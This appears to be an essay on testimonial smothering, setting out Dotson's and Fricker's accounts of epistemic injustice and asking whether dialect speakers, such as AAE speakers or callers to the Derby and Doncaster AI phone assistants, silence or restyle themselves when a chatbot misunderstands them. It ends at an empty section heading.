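# Testimonial smothering and chatbots: dialect, self-silencing and the quality of answers

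## Dialect, register and code-switching in conversations with chatbots

People type or speak to chatbots in their own variety of a language, and chatbots may handle some varieties worse than others. Speakers who notice this may change what they say, or say less. The philosopher Kristie Dotson coined the term testimonial smothering for cases where speakers cut their own testimony because they expect their audience not to understand it. Whether people do this with chatbots is a separate question from whether dialect speakers get worse answers, though both problems can arise in the same phone call.

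In July 2025, BBC Radio Derby tested the AI phone assistant used by Derby City Council, in the English Midlands. The assistant, Darcie, had replaced the council's main switchboard in 2023, which the council describes as a first for a UK local authority (*Council's digital helpers mark three years of success*). The council had since rebuilt the phone version on generative AI (*Council's digital helper Darcie gets next generation upgrade for phone calls*). The station's breakfast presenter, Becky Measures, who has a strong Derbyshire accent, made the call, and Darcie misunderstood her several times, the BBC reported in *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect*.

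Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, wrote that Measures used the words "mardy", meaning moaning or sulky, and "duck", a term of affection, on the call. The BBC traced them to a councillor, Hardyal Dhindsa, who alluded to them at a cabinet meeting as phrases Darcie was struggling to pick up. The discrepancy matters a little because typing might have helped if Darcie failed on Measures's vowels, but not if it failed on the word "mardy". A phone assistant usually turns speech into text before a language model works on it, and either step can go wrong. Nobody has published enough about the call to tell which step did.

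Dhindsa also told the meeting that the upgraded Darcie was successfully answering 58% of calls. That figure cannot show whether people who talk like Measures made up more than their share of the other 42%. The same upgrade added nine languages, including Polish, Punjabi, Somali and Urdu, but Darcie had trouble with a call from a local radio presenter.

### Dialect, register and error

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, shared by the people of a region or social group. Standard English is also a dialect, but it has prestige. Schools teach it, offices expect it, and most published text is in it. Linguists use the word "dialect" to classify and imply no judgement by it. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum writes that calling Tosk a dialect of Albanian is like calling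 the white-tailed deer a kind of deer. The distinction between a dialect and a separate language is mostly social and political. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) gives the standard example: people call the varieties of Chinese "dialects" although their speakers cannot understand one another, and call Swedish and Norwegian "languages" although their speakers generally can.

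Register is the style a speaker chooses for a situation, such as formal, casual or emotional. A speaker can change register without changing dialect. For example, "Could you advise me about this rash?" and "ugh what even is this rash" are both standard English, and speakers of other dialects have the same range. Anyone who tests chatbots has to separate register from dialect, because rewriting a prompt in dialect can easily make it more casual too, and a worse answer might then come from either change.

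Much of the research on chatbots and dialect concerns African American English (AAE), a variety spoken by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. Lisa Green explains in her survey chapter *African American English* that some speakers have it as a native variety and others as a second one. The status of AAE became a national controversy in December 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take its students' AAE into account in teaching them standard English. Newspapers treated the decision as an endorsement of slang. Pullum answers that AAE has a grammar, whereas slang consists of scattered words that people use within another language and has no grammar of its own. Within three weeks of the decision, the Linguistic Society of America also described AAE as "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

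The most familiar rule of African American English (AAE) is the zero copula, which lets speakers omit a form of "to be", as in "Sue runnin" for "Sue is running". According to Pullum, speakers can omit the verb only when it is in the present tense, unstressed and not negated, is not the first-person "am", and does not end a phrase. So "How you doin'?" is grammatical in AAE, but "What it?" for "What is it?" is not. "I was cool" keeps its "was", and "what color he is" keeps its "is". A merely careless speaker would drop those too. Standard English has similar limits on shortening the verb ("he's my brother" is fine, but nobody says "I don't know what color he's"), and Russian and Arabic omit it under comparable conditions of their own.

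Habitual "be" marks something as usual or repeated, and standard English has no special verb form for this. "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, so it can be true while she is asleep. "Sue be at the grocery store" means that she is often there. In a constructed example, a patient might tell a medical chatbot "my chest hurting" or "my chest be hurting". The first means that the pain is happening now, and the second means that it keeps coming back. A reader who takes the second for a clumsy version of the first misses the recurrence, which a doctor would want to know about.

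Stressed "been", which linguists often write BIN, places the start of something in the distant past. "Sue BIN singing" means that she began singing long ago and still is. Pullum's example, "She BEEN married", means that she is married and has been for a considerable time. A standard English speaker is likely to interpret it as "she has been married", which suggests that she is now divorced. The form is common in both rural and urban speech, according to ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online guide to AAE with examples from recorded conversations. Typed chat adds a difficulty because the meaning depends on stress, which typing does not record. Unless the user capitalizes the word, the chatbot receives "she been married" and can rely only on context to interpret it.

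### Two senses of code-switching

Code-switching, in the narrower sense linguists use, means alternating between languages or dialects. Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Code-switching*, quote a bilingual child who says of her teacher "Echte Name-si Christa", "her real name is Christa", putting a Turkish possessive ending on a German noun, which requires both grammars. People also switch between a local dialect and the dominant variety around them, and the reasons linguists have catalogued include the topic, the listener, the relationship between the speakers, prestige and the wish to signal group membership. Some bilinguals choose not to switch. Saraswat Brahmins in South India, for example, are fluent in both Konkani and Kannada but do not mix them, which one linguist attributed to the high prestige of Konkani there.

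In its wider and more popular sense, code-switching means adjusting one's whole manner to a social setting, including accent, grammar, tone, dress, jokes, the name one goes by and the parts of one's life one mentions. The two senses often overlap, but not always. A family that mixes Spanish and English at dinner is code-switching only in the narrow sense, because nobody is adjusting to a social setting. An employee who has always spoken standard English may still avoid mentioning her church or neighbourhood at work, which is code-switching only in the wider sense. Researchers can find the narrow kind in chatbot transcripts by looking at the words, but the wider kind is much harder to find because the transcripts don't show what users decided to leave out.

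### What a model learns from text

A large language model, the kind of program behind most current chatbots, consists of a large set of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers have the model repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in enormous quantities of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more likely. In the second phase, fine-tuning, developers adjust the numbers further using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, often sample answers and people's ratings of answers. Nobody has to enter rules of grammar in either phase. Whatever the model learns of standard English or AAE comes from how often their forms appear in the training data and what surrounds them.

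A shortage of dialect text might therefore lead a model to misread dialect grammar. If "be" before an "-ing" word is rare in the training text, more common patterns can outweigh it, and the model may treat "my chest be hurting" as a mistake for "is hurting". When Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024) tried to get software to distinguish habitual "be" from other uses of "be", they found that the habitual form is rare in the AAE data available to researchers. They add that when engineers do attend to the grammar of AAE, they often remove or neutralise the differences. Carolin Holtermann of the University of Hamburg told Burke that the web also contains what other people write about dialect speakers. A model could therefore pick up a good deal of contempt for a dialect while learning little of the dialect itself.

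None of this proves that a given model handles dialect badly. A small share of a huge body of text can still contain many examples, and models apply what they learn from one pattern to related ones. Early results on code-switching were mixed. Doğruöz and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which a model trained mainly on single-language text handled code-switched sentences better than older, purpose-built systems, but did much worse on them than on sentences in one language. Models have changed a great deal since then, so finding out how well today's models handle dialect requires testing them, not just measuring how much dialect is in their training text.

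### Understanding a dialect and answering in it

People who say that a chatbot should "speak" a dialect may mean either input adaptation or output adaptation. Input adaptation makes a model understand prompts in a dialect as well as those in standard English. Output adaptation makes it answer in the user's dialect or style. Derby's council promised input adaptation when Dhindsa said it would "teach Darcie to understand Derby phrases". Burke discusses chatbots that fail to understand dialects, then turns to output adaptation, citing a paper that suggests users may find a dialect-speaking AI warmer, more competent and more authentic.

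A chatbot can adapt to dialect in what it understands (input adaptation), in how it replies (output adaptation), or in both. It could understand dialect words such as "mardy" and still reply in formal standard English. Its makers could also have it call users "duck" while it still misunderstood them, which is easier because it takes only a few stock words. Whether a dialect-aware chatbot would help the people whom chatbots now misunderstand therefore depends on the kind of adaptation. Research on input adaptation needs to test whether users get better answers and no longer have to translate their own words. Output adaptation may not improve the model's understanding, so research on it needs to test how people react to a machine that talks like them, since some may feel welcome and others mocked.

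### Two claims and three responses

The claim that dialect speakers get worse answers from chatbots is often made together with the claim that they silence themselves, but either can be true without the other. One user may get poor answers for years without suspecting that her grammar has anything to do with it, while another may expect trouble and hold back from a model that would have understood him. Researchers can test the claim about answers without recruiting users, by sending a model the same question in two dialects and comparing the responses. To test the claim about self-silencing, they have to observe users or ask them, because it concerns what people would have said but didn't.

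When a chatbot seems not to understand, a person can change dialect instead of holding back. The woman whose chest be hurting can restyle her message, giving the same content in another dialect: "I keep getting chest pains." She can trim it to "chest pain", leaving out that it comes and goes because the chatbot got that part wrong last time. Or she can withdraw and not ask at all. Restyling takes effort and perhaps hurts her dignity, but it keeps the content intact. If she trims or withdraws, the chatbot gets less information than she had to give. Not all restyling is an injury, though. The Linguistic Society of America, in its resolution defending AAE, also said there were benefits in acquiring standard English, and plenty of people move between the two with no sense of loss.

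Similar responses appeared in South Yorkshire in 2026, where some doctors' surgeries answer the phone with an AI receptionist called Emma. *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, lists trouble with the Yorkshire accent as the most common complaint. Callers repeated themselves many times. When Emma could not make out a word, it asked them to spell it, sometimes in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet. Spelling has a safety purpose, since a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug, but the burden falls mostly on people with strong local accents or names uncommon in English. Several older patients said they were afraid of saying the wrong thing and being cut off. That fear might lead people to say less, though the watchdog did not record whether it had. Other patients went to the surgery in person, and some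 changed surgery altogether. In *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, Landymore (2026) quotes one patient who hung up and did not try to book: "I could never get it to understand me".

Emma's maker, QuantumLoopAI, replied in Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) that it had trained the system on a wide range of accents and dialects, and that Emma transfers a call to staff when it cannot understand the caller. The company also said that more than 90% of callers noticed better service. Healthwatch Doncaster warns that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong, and it found surgeries where the system was working well and patients who much preferred it. The complaints show that these problems happen, but not how often. They are also weak evidence about people typing to a chatbot, because they concern phone calls, and typing conveys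 grammar and vocabulary but not accent.

One of the watchdog's cases does bear on typed chat because of how it was recorded. A woman in serious pain rang her surgery, and Emma kept repeating itself and could not understand her. She ended up in tears, was told to go to A&E, and hung up. The call counts as answered in the figures the surgery sees. Similar problems are hidden in chatbot logs, where a restyled prompt looks as if a standard English speaker wrote it, a trimmed one merely looks short, and a person who gave up before typing anything does not appear.

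## What testimonial smothering is

Kristie Dotson, a professor at the University of Michigan, took an interest in why people fall silent long before she became a philosopher. When she was 15, her family lost its home and had to split up. She went to live with her father, while her mother and baby sister lived in the car. In an interview for The Feminist Wire's *Feminists We Love*, she recalls that even people willing to help couldn't, because they did not understand what help would look like and she could not tell them. She tried, but "they didn't know how to listen", and eventually she stopped talking. Some of that silence was coerced, she says, and some of it was "simply the best option". She began to wonder why people so often reject an unfamiliar story and then treat it as a problem with the speaker.

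### What a speaker needs from a listener

In philosophy, testimony is any act of telling somebody something, not only what a witness says in court. It does not have to involve words. *A Taxonomy of Testimonial Smothering*, a master's thesis (Mohamed, 2022), includes the borrowed example of a person who nods when asked whether any coffee is left.

Dotson (2011), in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing*, bases her argument on speakers' dependence on listeners. Even a speaker who knows something and says it clearly can fail to tell anyone. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, explain that Dotson takes her standard for a successful exchange from the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby. Under this standard, the listener has to understand both the speaker's words and what the speaker is doing with them. If a guest says "it's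 cold in here" to ask the host to shut the window, and the host just agrees that the evening is chilly, the host has understood the words but missed the request.

Slips like the host's are common. Dotson reserves the term epistemic violence ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) for cases where a listener fails to give a speaker this understanding because of pernicious ignorance. The listener need not intend the failure or bear the speaker any ill will.

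Dotson calls ignorance pernicious if it is predictable and harms someone in a given context. Suppose the people of a town have their own word for a common heart medicine. A tourist will predictably not know the word, but this harms nobody. A pharmacist who has just moved there won't know it either, and she may send a sick customer home without the medicine. Whether ignorance is pernicious therefore depends on the setting, including how much power each person has in it. Much of the ignorance that concerns Dotson comes from social position. A person's race, sex and income affect what she has had the chance to learn, so one group can be predictably ignorant of things that another group knows from daily life.

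### Quieting, smothering and disbelief

Dotson describes two forms of silencing. In testimonial quieting, the audience does not recognise the speaker as a knower, someone capable of knowing the thing in question, and so does not treat her words as information. Vince (2018), in *Testimonial Smothering and Pornography*, reports Dotson's example of audiences who fail to take Black women seriously because of ignorance about Black women as knowers. In testimonial smothering, the speaker limits her own testimony in advance to content that her audience has shown it can understand.

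1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) illustrates the difference with a woman on a company board. If her male colleagues reject her prediction out of prejudice, they have quieted her. If she keeps the prediction to herself because she expects them to give her too little credit, she has smothered it. This example makes smothering sound like a response to expected disbelief, but Dotson's definition is about whether the audience can understand. The board could trust the woman completely and still misunderstand her prediction. The distinction matters for dialect because a listener who hears the African American English sentence "She BEEN married" may believe the speaker but mistakenly conclude that the woman it describes is divorced.

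Dotson was responding to an older idea, testimonial injustice. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, says that a speaker suffers it when a listener gives her less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white girl. The evidence shows that whoever beat her led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has distorted their judgement of him as a speaker. She calls this injustice systematic because Robinson faces the same prejudice in every other part of his life. Referees at a scientific journal who distrust a certain research method may also do an author an injustice,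 but Fricker calls that kind incidental.

Fricker also thinks a speaker's accent can slightly raise or lower their credibility. It will seldom make a listener reject an obviously believable statement outright, she thinks, but a small loss of credibility is sometimes enough to make the listener disbelieve what the speaker says.

Fricker's account leaves out honest mistakes. She imagines an ethicist who looks a man up online, finds him listed under medical sciences and gives little weight to his views on ethics. He is actually an ethicist employed by a medical department. Fricker says this does him no testimonial injustice, even if the search had been careless, because the error involves no prejudice. Dotson's account starts from ignorance and the harm it does, so it can cover a mistake made without prejudice if the ignorance was predictable and harmed someone. A listener who has nothing against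 a dialect but has never learned its grammar would be innocent on Fricker's account, but might still take part in silencing someone on Dotson's.

Fricker notes that people can fall silent even when nobody has dismissed them. She argues that power can work passively, just as a traffic warden affects where people park even on days when the warden fines nobody. In her example of a society where women are never supposed to contradict men, a man may silence a woman just by being a man. This is close to smothering, but Fricker attributes the woman's silence to shared ideas about whose word counts, rather than to what the speaker thinks the listener will make of her words, as Dotson does.

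### The three circumstances

People often keep things to themselves for ordinary reasons, such as tact or wanting to get off the phone. Dotson distinguishes smothering by describing three circumstances in which it happens, and she regards it as coerced even though the speaker herself chooses what to leave out.

The content has to be both unsafe and risky. According to Warman's *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* (2021), Dotson calls testimony unsafe when an audience could easily fail to understand it fully, and risky when misunderstanding could lead to false beliefs that cause social, political or material harm. A lecture on tensor calculus is unsafe for most audiences but not risky, because misunderstanding it harms nobody.

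The audience must also show the speaker that it is incompetent with this content. For Dotson, a competent listener can understand what she hears and notice when she has not understood. Dotson gives the example of attending a physics lecture herself. As a layperson she can't follow all of it, but she can easily tell which parts she is missing, so she still counts as competent.

A listener who has understood only half of a lecture can still be competent if she knows that she is lost, because she can ask a question or at least avoid drawing conclusions. If she doesn't know, she fills the gap with whatever seems likely to her, and neither she nor the speaker has any reason to correct it. The false beliefs that make testimony risky come mostly from listeners who don't know that they have misunderstood. A doctor who hears "my chest be hurting" and asks what the patient means can still get the history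 right. If he assumes without asking that it means "my chest is hurting", he will confidently write down the wrong thing.

Finally, the incompetence must follow from pernicious ignorance, or appear to. The definition includes appearance because speakers have to judge a listener's understanding from questions, tone and facial expressions. Joly Chock and Matheson point out that the speaker's assessment depends on whether the audience seems able to understand, not on whether it is. A listener who would have understood can therefore still cause smothering by giving the wrong impression.

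### Domestic violence and a conversation in a library

Dotson's first case concerns women of colour who stay silent about domestic violence, and it draws on work by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. When a Black woman reports that her husband hits her, some listeners will take her account of one man as evidence for the stereotype that Black men are violent. Her testimony is unsafe because they can so easily take it this way, and risky because the stereotype hurts Black people in general. Dotson writes that some African Americans, though certainly not all, have come to see such testimony as damaging to their communities, and that the silence often harms the victims. Crenshaw adds that white Americans have hardly come to terms with domestic violence either, but race gives people of colour another reason to keep quiet.

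The pressure also affects Black men who have suffered sexual violence from Black women. Giladi (2024) explains in *Making Sense of Erotically Oppressive Lifeworlds* that these men may fear reinforcing a different myth, that of the aggressive Black matriarch. Giladi argues that speakers edit what they say to protect their whole group as well as themselves.

The second case comes from Cassandra Byers Harvin's 1996 article "Conversations I Can't Have". Harvin was working in a public library when a white woman asked what she was researching. Harvin answered, "raising black sons in this society". The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons, in a tone that suggested to Harvin that the woman thought she was making something out of nothing. Harvin politely pretended to be running out of time and got away.

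The woman's tone suggested that she lacked competence in Dotson's sense, because it implied that she already had the answer to her question. Asking is normally a sign of competence, since people ask when they know that they don't know something. Her ignorance was predictable, because she had probably never had to raise a Black child in the United States. Mohamed thinks this ignorance harmed Harvin by casting doubt on her as a knower and by pushing her into silence.

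The risk in Harvin's testimony is less clear. A listener who hears testimony about domestic violence can come away with a specific and damaging belief, while the woman in the library might have gone on thinking what she thought before. Joly Chock and Matheson say that for Dotson the conversation would have been harmful as well as fruitless, but the harm is smaller and harder to name than in the domestic violence case. The library is still the better example of a listener demonstrating incompetence, because a single person does it aloud to the speaker who then goes quiet.

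Smothering also depends on the topic. Nothing suggests that Harvin would have refused to answer the same woman's question about an everyday matter. Davis (2021), in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, draws a related distinction within academic philosophy, between testimonial injustice that targets people for who they are and testimonial injustice that targets them for the content of their work.

### Are all three circumstances necessary?

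Philosophers who use Dotson's account disagree about whether the three circumstances it describes are necessary for smothering. Joly Chock and Matheson treat them as conditions that any case must meet. Warman says that Dotson gives no necessary or sufficient conditions and only describes what regularly accompanies smothering. Vince finds the text unclear and takes no position. But she also considers the objection that any speech a person would rather not have uttered might now count as smothering, and replies that the three circumstances must still be met. That reply works only if at least some of them are necessary.

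Mohamed proposes keeping two of the three circumstances. The content has to be risky, and the listener has to signal incompetence, since otherwise the listener has done nothing to the speaker, who has merely chosen not to raise a touchy subject. Mohamed is willing to drop the third, that the incompetence comes from pernicious ignorance, and suggests that prejudice could cause it just as well. But she also says smothering is necessarily a form of epistemic violence, which Dotson defines as a failure due to pernicious ignorance. Either prejudice counts as a kind of ignorance, which brings back the third circumstance, or the definition of epistemic violence has to change too.

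Warman would loosen the second circumstance instead. Dotson requires a demonstration of incompetence in order to exclude speakers who distrust their listeners for no good reason. Warman thinks this is too strict, and that a listener's failure to show competence should be enough. What people know about their society, or about the kind of person in front of them, can give them good reason to expect not to be understood. Dotson's own first case supports this. A woman deciding whether to call the police about her husband may never have met the officer who will turn up, in which case the officer cannot have demonstrated incompetence to her.

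Warman's version is harder to apply because an observer has to decide whether the speaker's expectation was reasonable. In Harvin's case, one can point to the question and the tone, but when someone never tried to speak, the only evidence is her account of why she didn't, and sometimes there isn't even that. Still, a strict reading would exclude people who have learned from long experience not to bother, so Warman's version seems better, provided that somebody checks where the expectation came from.

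### Emptying, altering and echoing

In both of Dotson's cases, the speaker says nothing on the subject. Mohamed argued that the same circumstances can also lead to milder and stranger results. She calls Dotson's kind of smothering emptying, because the speaker removes everything relevant to the topic, as Harvin did when she claimed to be short of time. In altering, the speaker stays on the topic but replaces what she would have said with something compatible with it and easier for the audience to understand. In echoing, she says something incompatible with what she believes, usually what the audience expects to hear.

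The example of altering comes from the scholar Leila Ahmed, who attended a panel on women in Islam at an American women's studies conference in 1980. Ahmed thought the three Arab women on the panel described women's oppression far too mildly, and she kept objecting from the audience. Two years later she wrote that she understood why they had done so. Americans "knew" that Muslims were backward and that Muslim women were uniquely oppressed, and one American feminist had insisted to her that women in Islam had no souls. Ahmed concluded that an Arab speaker was almost compelled to tone things down for such an audience. Her reading is persuasive, but the case as Mohamed presents it includes nothing from the panellists about why they spoke as they did, and they may have believed everything they said.

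To illustrate echoing, Mohamed invents an employee called Ali, the only non-white person at his company. The chief executive asks the staff what they think of the monthly diversity workshop and adds that the company is becoming more inclusive. Ali thinks the workshop is for show, but he agrees because he is afraid of losing his job. Mohamed considers echoing the worst of the three, because Harvin and the panellists at least avoided saying anything they didn't believe.

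Ali's case is a doubtful example of smothering, however, because his boss might understand his criticism and fire him for it. Vince's extension of the concept raises the same problem. She applies it to women who agree to sex they do not want. Her example, which Mohamed also uses, is a woman called Edina, who consents because she suspects that her partner may become violent or leave her if she refuses. Vince links this to ignorance by arguing that widespread myths about rape stop men from recognising a refusal. Dotson's account applies when the man misunderstands in this way, but if he understands and threatens her anyway, fear of punishment silences her. Vince says that smothering is only one of the reasons such women consent.

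Mohamed's categories are useful for dialect because they separate changes in content from changes in form. A patient who rephrases "my chest be hurting" in standard English has not smothered any of her testimony, although she may have lost something else by hiding the way she talks, which other philosophers call cultural smothering. If she cuts it to "chest pain", she has altered her testimony in Mohamed's sense, because what remains is still true and relevant.

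### Silence in the clinic

Warman uses the concept to try to explain a measured pattern of silence. He cites estimates that about two-thirds of women who have experienced domestic violence do not tell health workers about it, and a more recent figure suggesting that health workers identify only 5% of patients with such a history. Many of the women would prefer to be asked. Warman argues that smothering best explains why most of them keep quiet.

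Much of the evidence fits. In a 1998 study by McCauley and colleagues, which Warman relies on heavily, women said they expected health workers to blame them for the abuse. One compared going to hospital about domestic violence with going to a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, where, she said, the doctors look at you as if you were dirty. Women of every social background associated domestic violence with people poorer than themselves. The women often feared contempt rather than a false belief, and Warman explicitly extends Dotson's account to cover this.

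Other reasons for silence don't fit the idea of smothering well. A third of the women in the same study said they were afraid of what their abuser would do if he found out. Some immigrant women in the American Midwest feared deportation, and some mothers did not want anyone to examine their children for sexual abuse. These women would have good reason to stay silent even if the doctor understood them correctly. The 5% figure is also partly a result of doctors not asking. Smothering probably explains part of the silence, which is all that Warman claims at the start of his paper. To call it the best explanation for the majority, he would need to know how many women kept quiet mainly because they expected the doctor to misunderstand or despise them. His evidence, which comes mostly from the United States and Britain, does not show this.

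### Smothering as paternalism

Joly Chock and Matheson ask whether it is wrong for people to smother their testimony. They classify smothering as epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with what someone can find out, without consulting them, in order to improve what they believe. The standard example is the American rules of evidence, which allow a judge to keep a defendant's accurate criminal record from jurors because they tend to give it too much weight. A woman who says nothing about her violent husband likewise withholds, without consulting her audience, a truth they would probably misuse. Her silence keeps them from forming a false belief about Black men.

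Joly Chock and Matheson then argue that she is entitled to do this. They borrow a test from the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij. Under it, such interference is justified if the interferer's other reasons do not conflict with the aim of improving beliefs, and if the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will end up better informed. They think smothering passes because the speaker's moral reasons and her reasons to do with knowledge both favour silence, and because the audience has already shown her how it would respond to the truth.

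It is hard to dispute that nobody owes testimony to an audience like this, but the argument for that conclusion is weaker. Paternalism requires the speaker to act at least partly for the listener's good, and Harvin seems to have pretended to be busy to get out of an unpleasant conversation. Joly Chock and Matheson concede that even in the domestic violence case, the woman's main aim is to protect Black men, and that better-informed listeners are a means to that end. The claim that her reasons all support silence is even harder to accept. A woman whose husband beats her has an urgent reason to tell someone, because she needs help. Dotson's case is painful because that reason conflicts with her reasons for silence. A judge gives up nothing by keeping a criminal record from a jury, but a woman who stays silent to protect her audience from a false belief may have to go home to her husband without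 getting help.

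## Whether smothering can occur when the listener is a chatbot

Dotson wrote about people listening to other people. A chatbot has no race, sex or income that would explain what it fails to understand, and it may not be capable of knowledge or ignorance in the way the woman in the library was. Dotson's account might therefore not apply to chatbots at all, however badly they handle dialect.

### A tenant and a leak

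Imagine a tenant who speaks African American English (AAE) and has a leak under her kitchen sink. Her landlord has known about it for months and done nothing. Now the floor is rotting, and he wants her to pay for it. Suppose that where she lives, a landlord who ignores a leak for that long can't charge the tenant for the damage. How long he has known is then the most important fact she has. She asks a chatbot for advice, and she could write any of these messages:

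| Version | Message | His long knowledge of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Full | "My landlord been knowing about the leak under my sink. Now the floor rotting and he saying I have to pay for it. Do I?" | Included |
| Restyled | "My landlord has known about the leak under my sink for a long time. Now the floor is rotting and he's saying I have to pay for it. Do I?" | Included |
| Trimmed | "There's a leak under my sink and the floor is rotting. My landlord is saying I have to pay for it. Do I?" | Missing |

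The full version is grammatical AAE. Kortenhoven (2025), in *I'm Knowing*, cites "Sue BIN knowing he died", which means that Sue has known for a long time that he died. The stressed "been", written BIN, affects whether such a sentence is grammatical. Green, in *-ing as an Agreement Marker in African American English*, marks "Dee knowing the answers", which lacks it, as ungrammatical.

There is also an unstressed "been", which doesn't imply a long time. In one tweet that Kortenhoven collected, "I been knowin you how long?" means "How long have I known you?" Writing does not show stress, so Kortenhoven, a native speaker of AAE, counted the two forms together in 2,271 tweets. Even a fluent reader could take the tenant to mean only that her landlord has known about the leak, without saying for how long. That reader would probably guess how long from the state of the floor, or ask.

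### Cultural smothering

Falbo and LaCroix (2022), in *Est-ce que Vous Compute?*, argue that AI can push people into silencing themselves. They begin with code-switching in its wider sense and think much of it is welcome. Teenagers use slang to show they belong, and drag performers trade mock insults that build solidarity. But people also switch under pressure. In the film *Sorry to Bother You*, a Black telemarketer starts to succeed once an older colleague teaches him to use his "white voice", but he drifts away from his friends and family. In 2017, a manager at the clothing chain Banana Republic told Destiny Tompkins, a young Black employee, that her braids were "too urban" and that she would get no more shifts until she took them out.

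Falbo and LaCroix count it as self-silencing when people change themselves like this to keep a job or avoid harm. Dotson describes a speaker who cuts what she says, and Falbo and LaCroix extend the idea to people who hide how they talk, dress or behave, which they call cultural smothering. The extension is considerable, since Tompkins had no testimony to withhold and her manager did not misunderstand anything she said. The tenant's restyled message also shows how different the two ideas are, because it keeps all of her testimony but not her dialect.

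Falbo and LaCroix think people under this pressure are often in a double bind, which the philosopher Marilyn Frye defined as a situation with very few options, all of which expose the person to some penalty. Tompkins can take out her braids, which hides part of herself and helps keep the store's standard in place, or she can refuse and lose her income. Following Sukaina Hirji, they add that a person in this position chooses freely in a sense, but every option damages her interests.

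Falbo and LaCroix then apply this to AI. Language models learn mostly from text that over-represents dominant groups, and the people who build them tend to treat language as a way of moving information, which leaves out much of what tone and dialect convey. They conclude that if such systems require people to conform to dominant norms, then the systems encode pernicious ignorance, and people outside the dominant groups will have to smother part of their culture to use them.

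Falbo and LaCroix argue from examples and measure nothing. None of the people in their examples changes what they say, or how they say it, for a chatbot. The closest example is software that searches tweets for offensive language and wrongly flags tweets in AAE more often than others. A platform that acts on those flags silences the writers. The writers would be silencing themselves only if they noticed what was happening and began to write differently or stopped writing.

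*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) comes closer to the tenant's situation. It tested language models that developers had adjusted to produce less toxic text, and its results suggest that these models understood AAE poorly. The paper tested models rather than users, but it predicts that AAE speakers might have to switch to standard English to get good service, which it calls a microaggression, and that this might put them off using such systems altogether.

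### How tight the bind is

If the chatbot misreads the tenant's dialect, she can either write as she normally would and get worse advice, or change her style, which takes effort and perhaps means losing some dignity. But her position is a good deal easier than Tompkins's, because the manager controlled Tompkins's wages, whereas the tenant can close the window and ring a tenants' advice line. Nobody need see what she typed. It isn't obvious that a person alone with a program hides her identity from anyone by changing her grammar, any more than by typing a date in the format a web form requires.

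The bind is worse when the chatbot is the only way to reach a service. If a council or a doctors' surgery puts an AI assistant on its main phone line, callers can't easily avoid it, and they have to make themselves understood by it or go without. A tenant whose housing association handles repairs through a chatbot would be in much the same position as Tompkins.

Falbo and LaCroix's argument also depends on chatbots giving worse answers to questions written in dialect. If the model interprets "been knowing" correctly, the tenant can write as she likes without getting a worse answer. She may still believe she is in a bind and act on that belief, but better information would free her. Tompkins was stuck even though she understood her situation perfectly well.

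### AI as judge, speaker and listener

Much of the earlier philosophical work on AI and epistemic injustice concerns systems that judge people. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) reviews this work (this is a different Mohamed from the one who divided smothering into emptying, altering and echoing). One of its examples is a score that predicts a patient's risk of opioid misuse and thereby fixes what "addiction" means without any human involvement. Another is a prisoner whom a risk-scoring program wrongly kept from parole, and who stayed in prison even after he gave his supervisors evidence for his case. People have little chance to smother their testimony with systems like these, because the systems don't converse with them.

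Kay and colleagues mostly treat generative AI as a speaker. They worry that it repeats falsehoods about marginalised people to a huge audience that trusts it too much. In a 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ChatGPT repeated the claim that grieving families from the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Someone who believes this will discount what those families say. Kay and colleagues mention testimonial smothering in one sentence, as part of the long-term damage to public knowledge. They describe it as a speaker holding back her testimony "entirely" because she is so used to being silenced or misunderstood. Taken literally, that would exclude the tenant who only trims her testimony, although Dotson's definition covers her.

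Two of their ideas do apply to AI as a listener. The first, generative hermeneutical ignorance ("hermeneutical" means to do with interpretation), is a model's lack of the cultural understanding it would need to interpret people's experiences. Their example is a set of images from the AI image generator Midjourney in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors pose for group selfies with broad modern American smiles. The second, access injustice, occurs when a system gives people worse information because of who they are. When researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, about Israeli airstrikes, it gave higher death tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew. The tenant's problem would be a dialect version of this, but a difference between two languages in one old model is poor evidence about two dialects in a current one.

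*Equity Bias* (2026) states that AI systems commit both testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, the two kinds Fricker distinguished, but neither fits the tenant's case well. Testimonial injustice is about credibility, and a chatbot that reads "been knowing" as "knows" has not disbelieved her. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people can't make sense of an experience, or can't get it across, because the shared stock of concepts lacks the one they need. Here the concept is not lacking, since Standard English speakers have the idea of knowing something for a long time and the tenant's grammar has a special marker for it. The problem is the listener's ignorance of that marker, so Dotson's account, which emphasizes ignorance in the listener, fits the case better.

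### Whether a prompt is testimony

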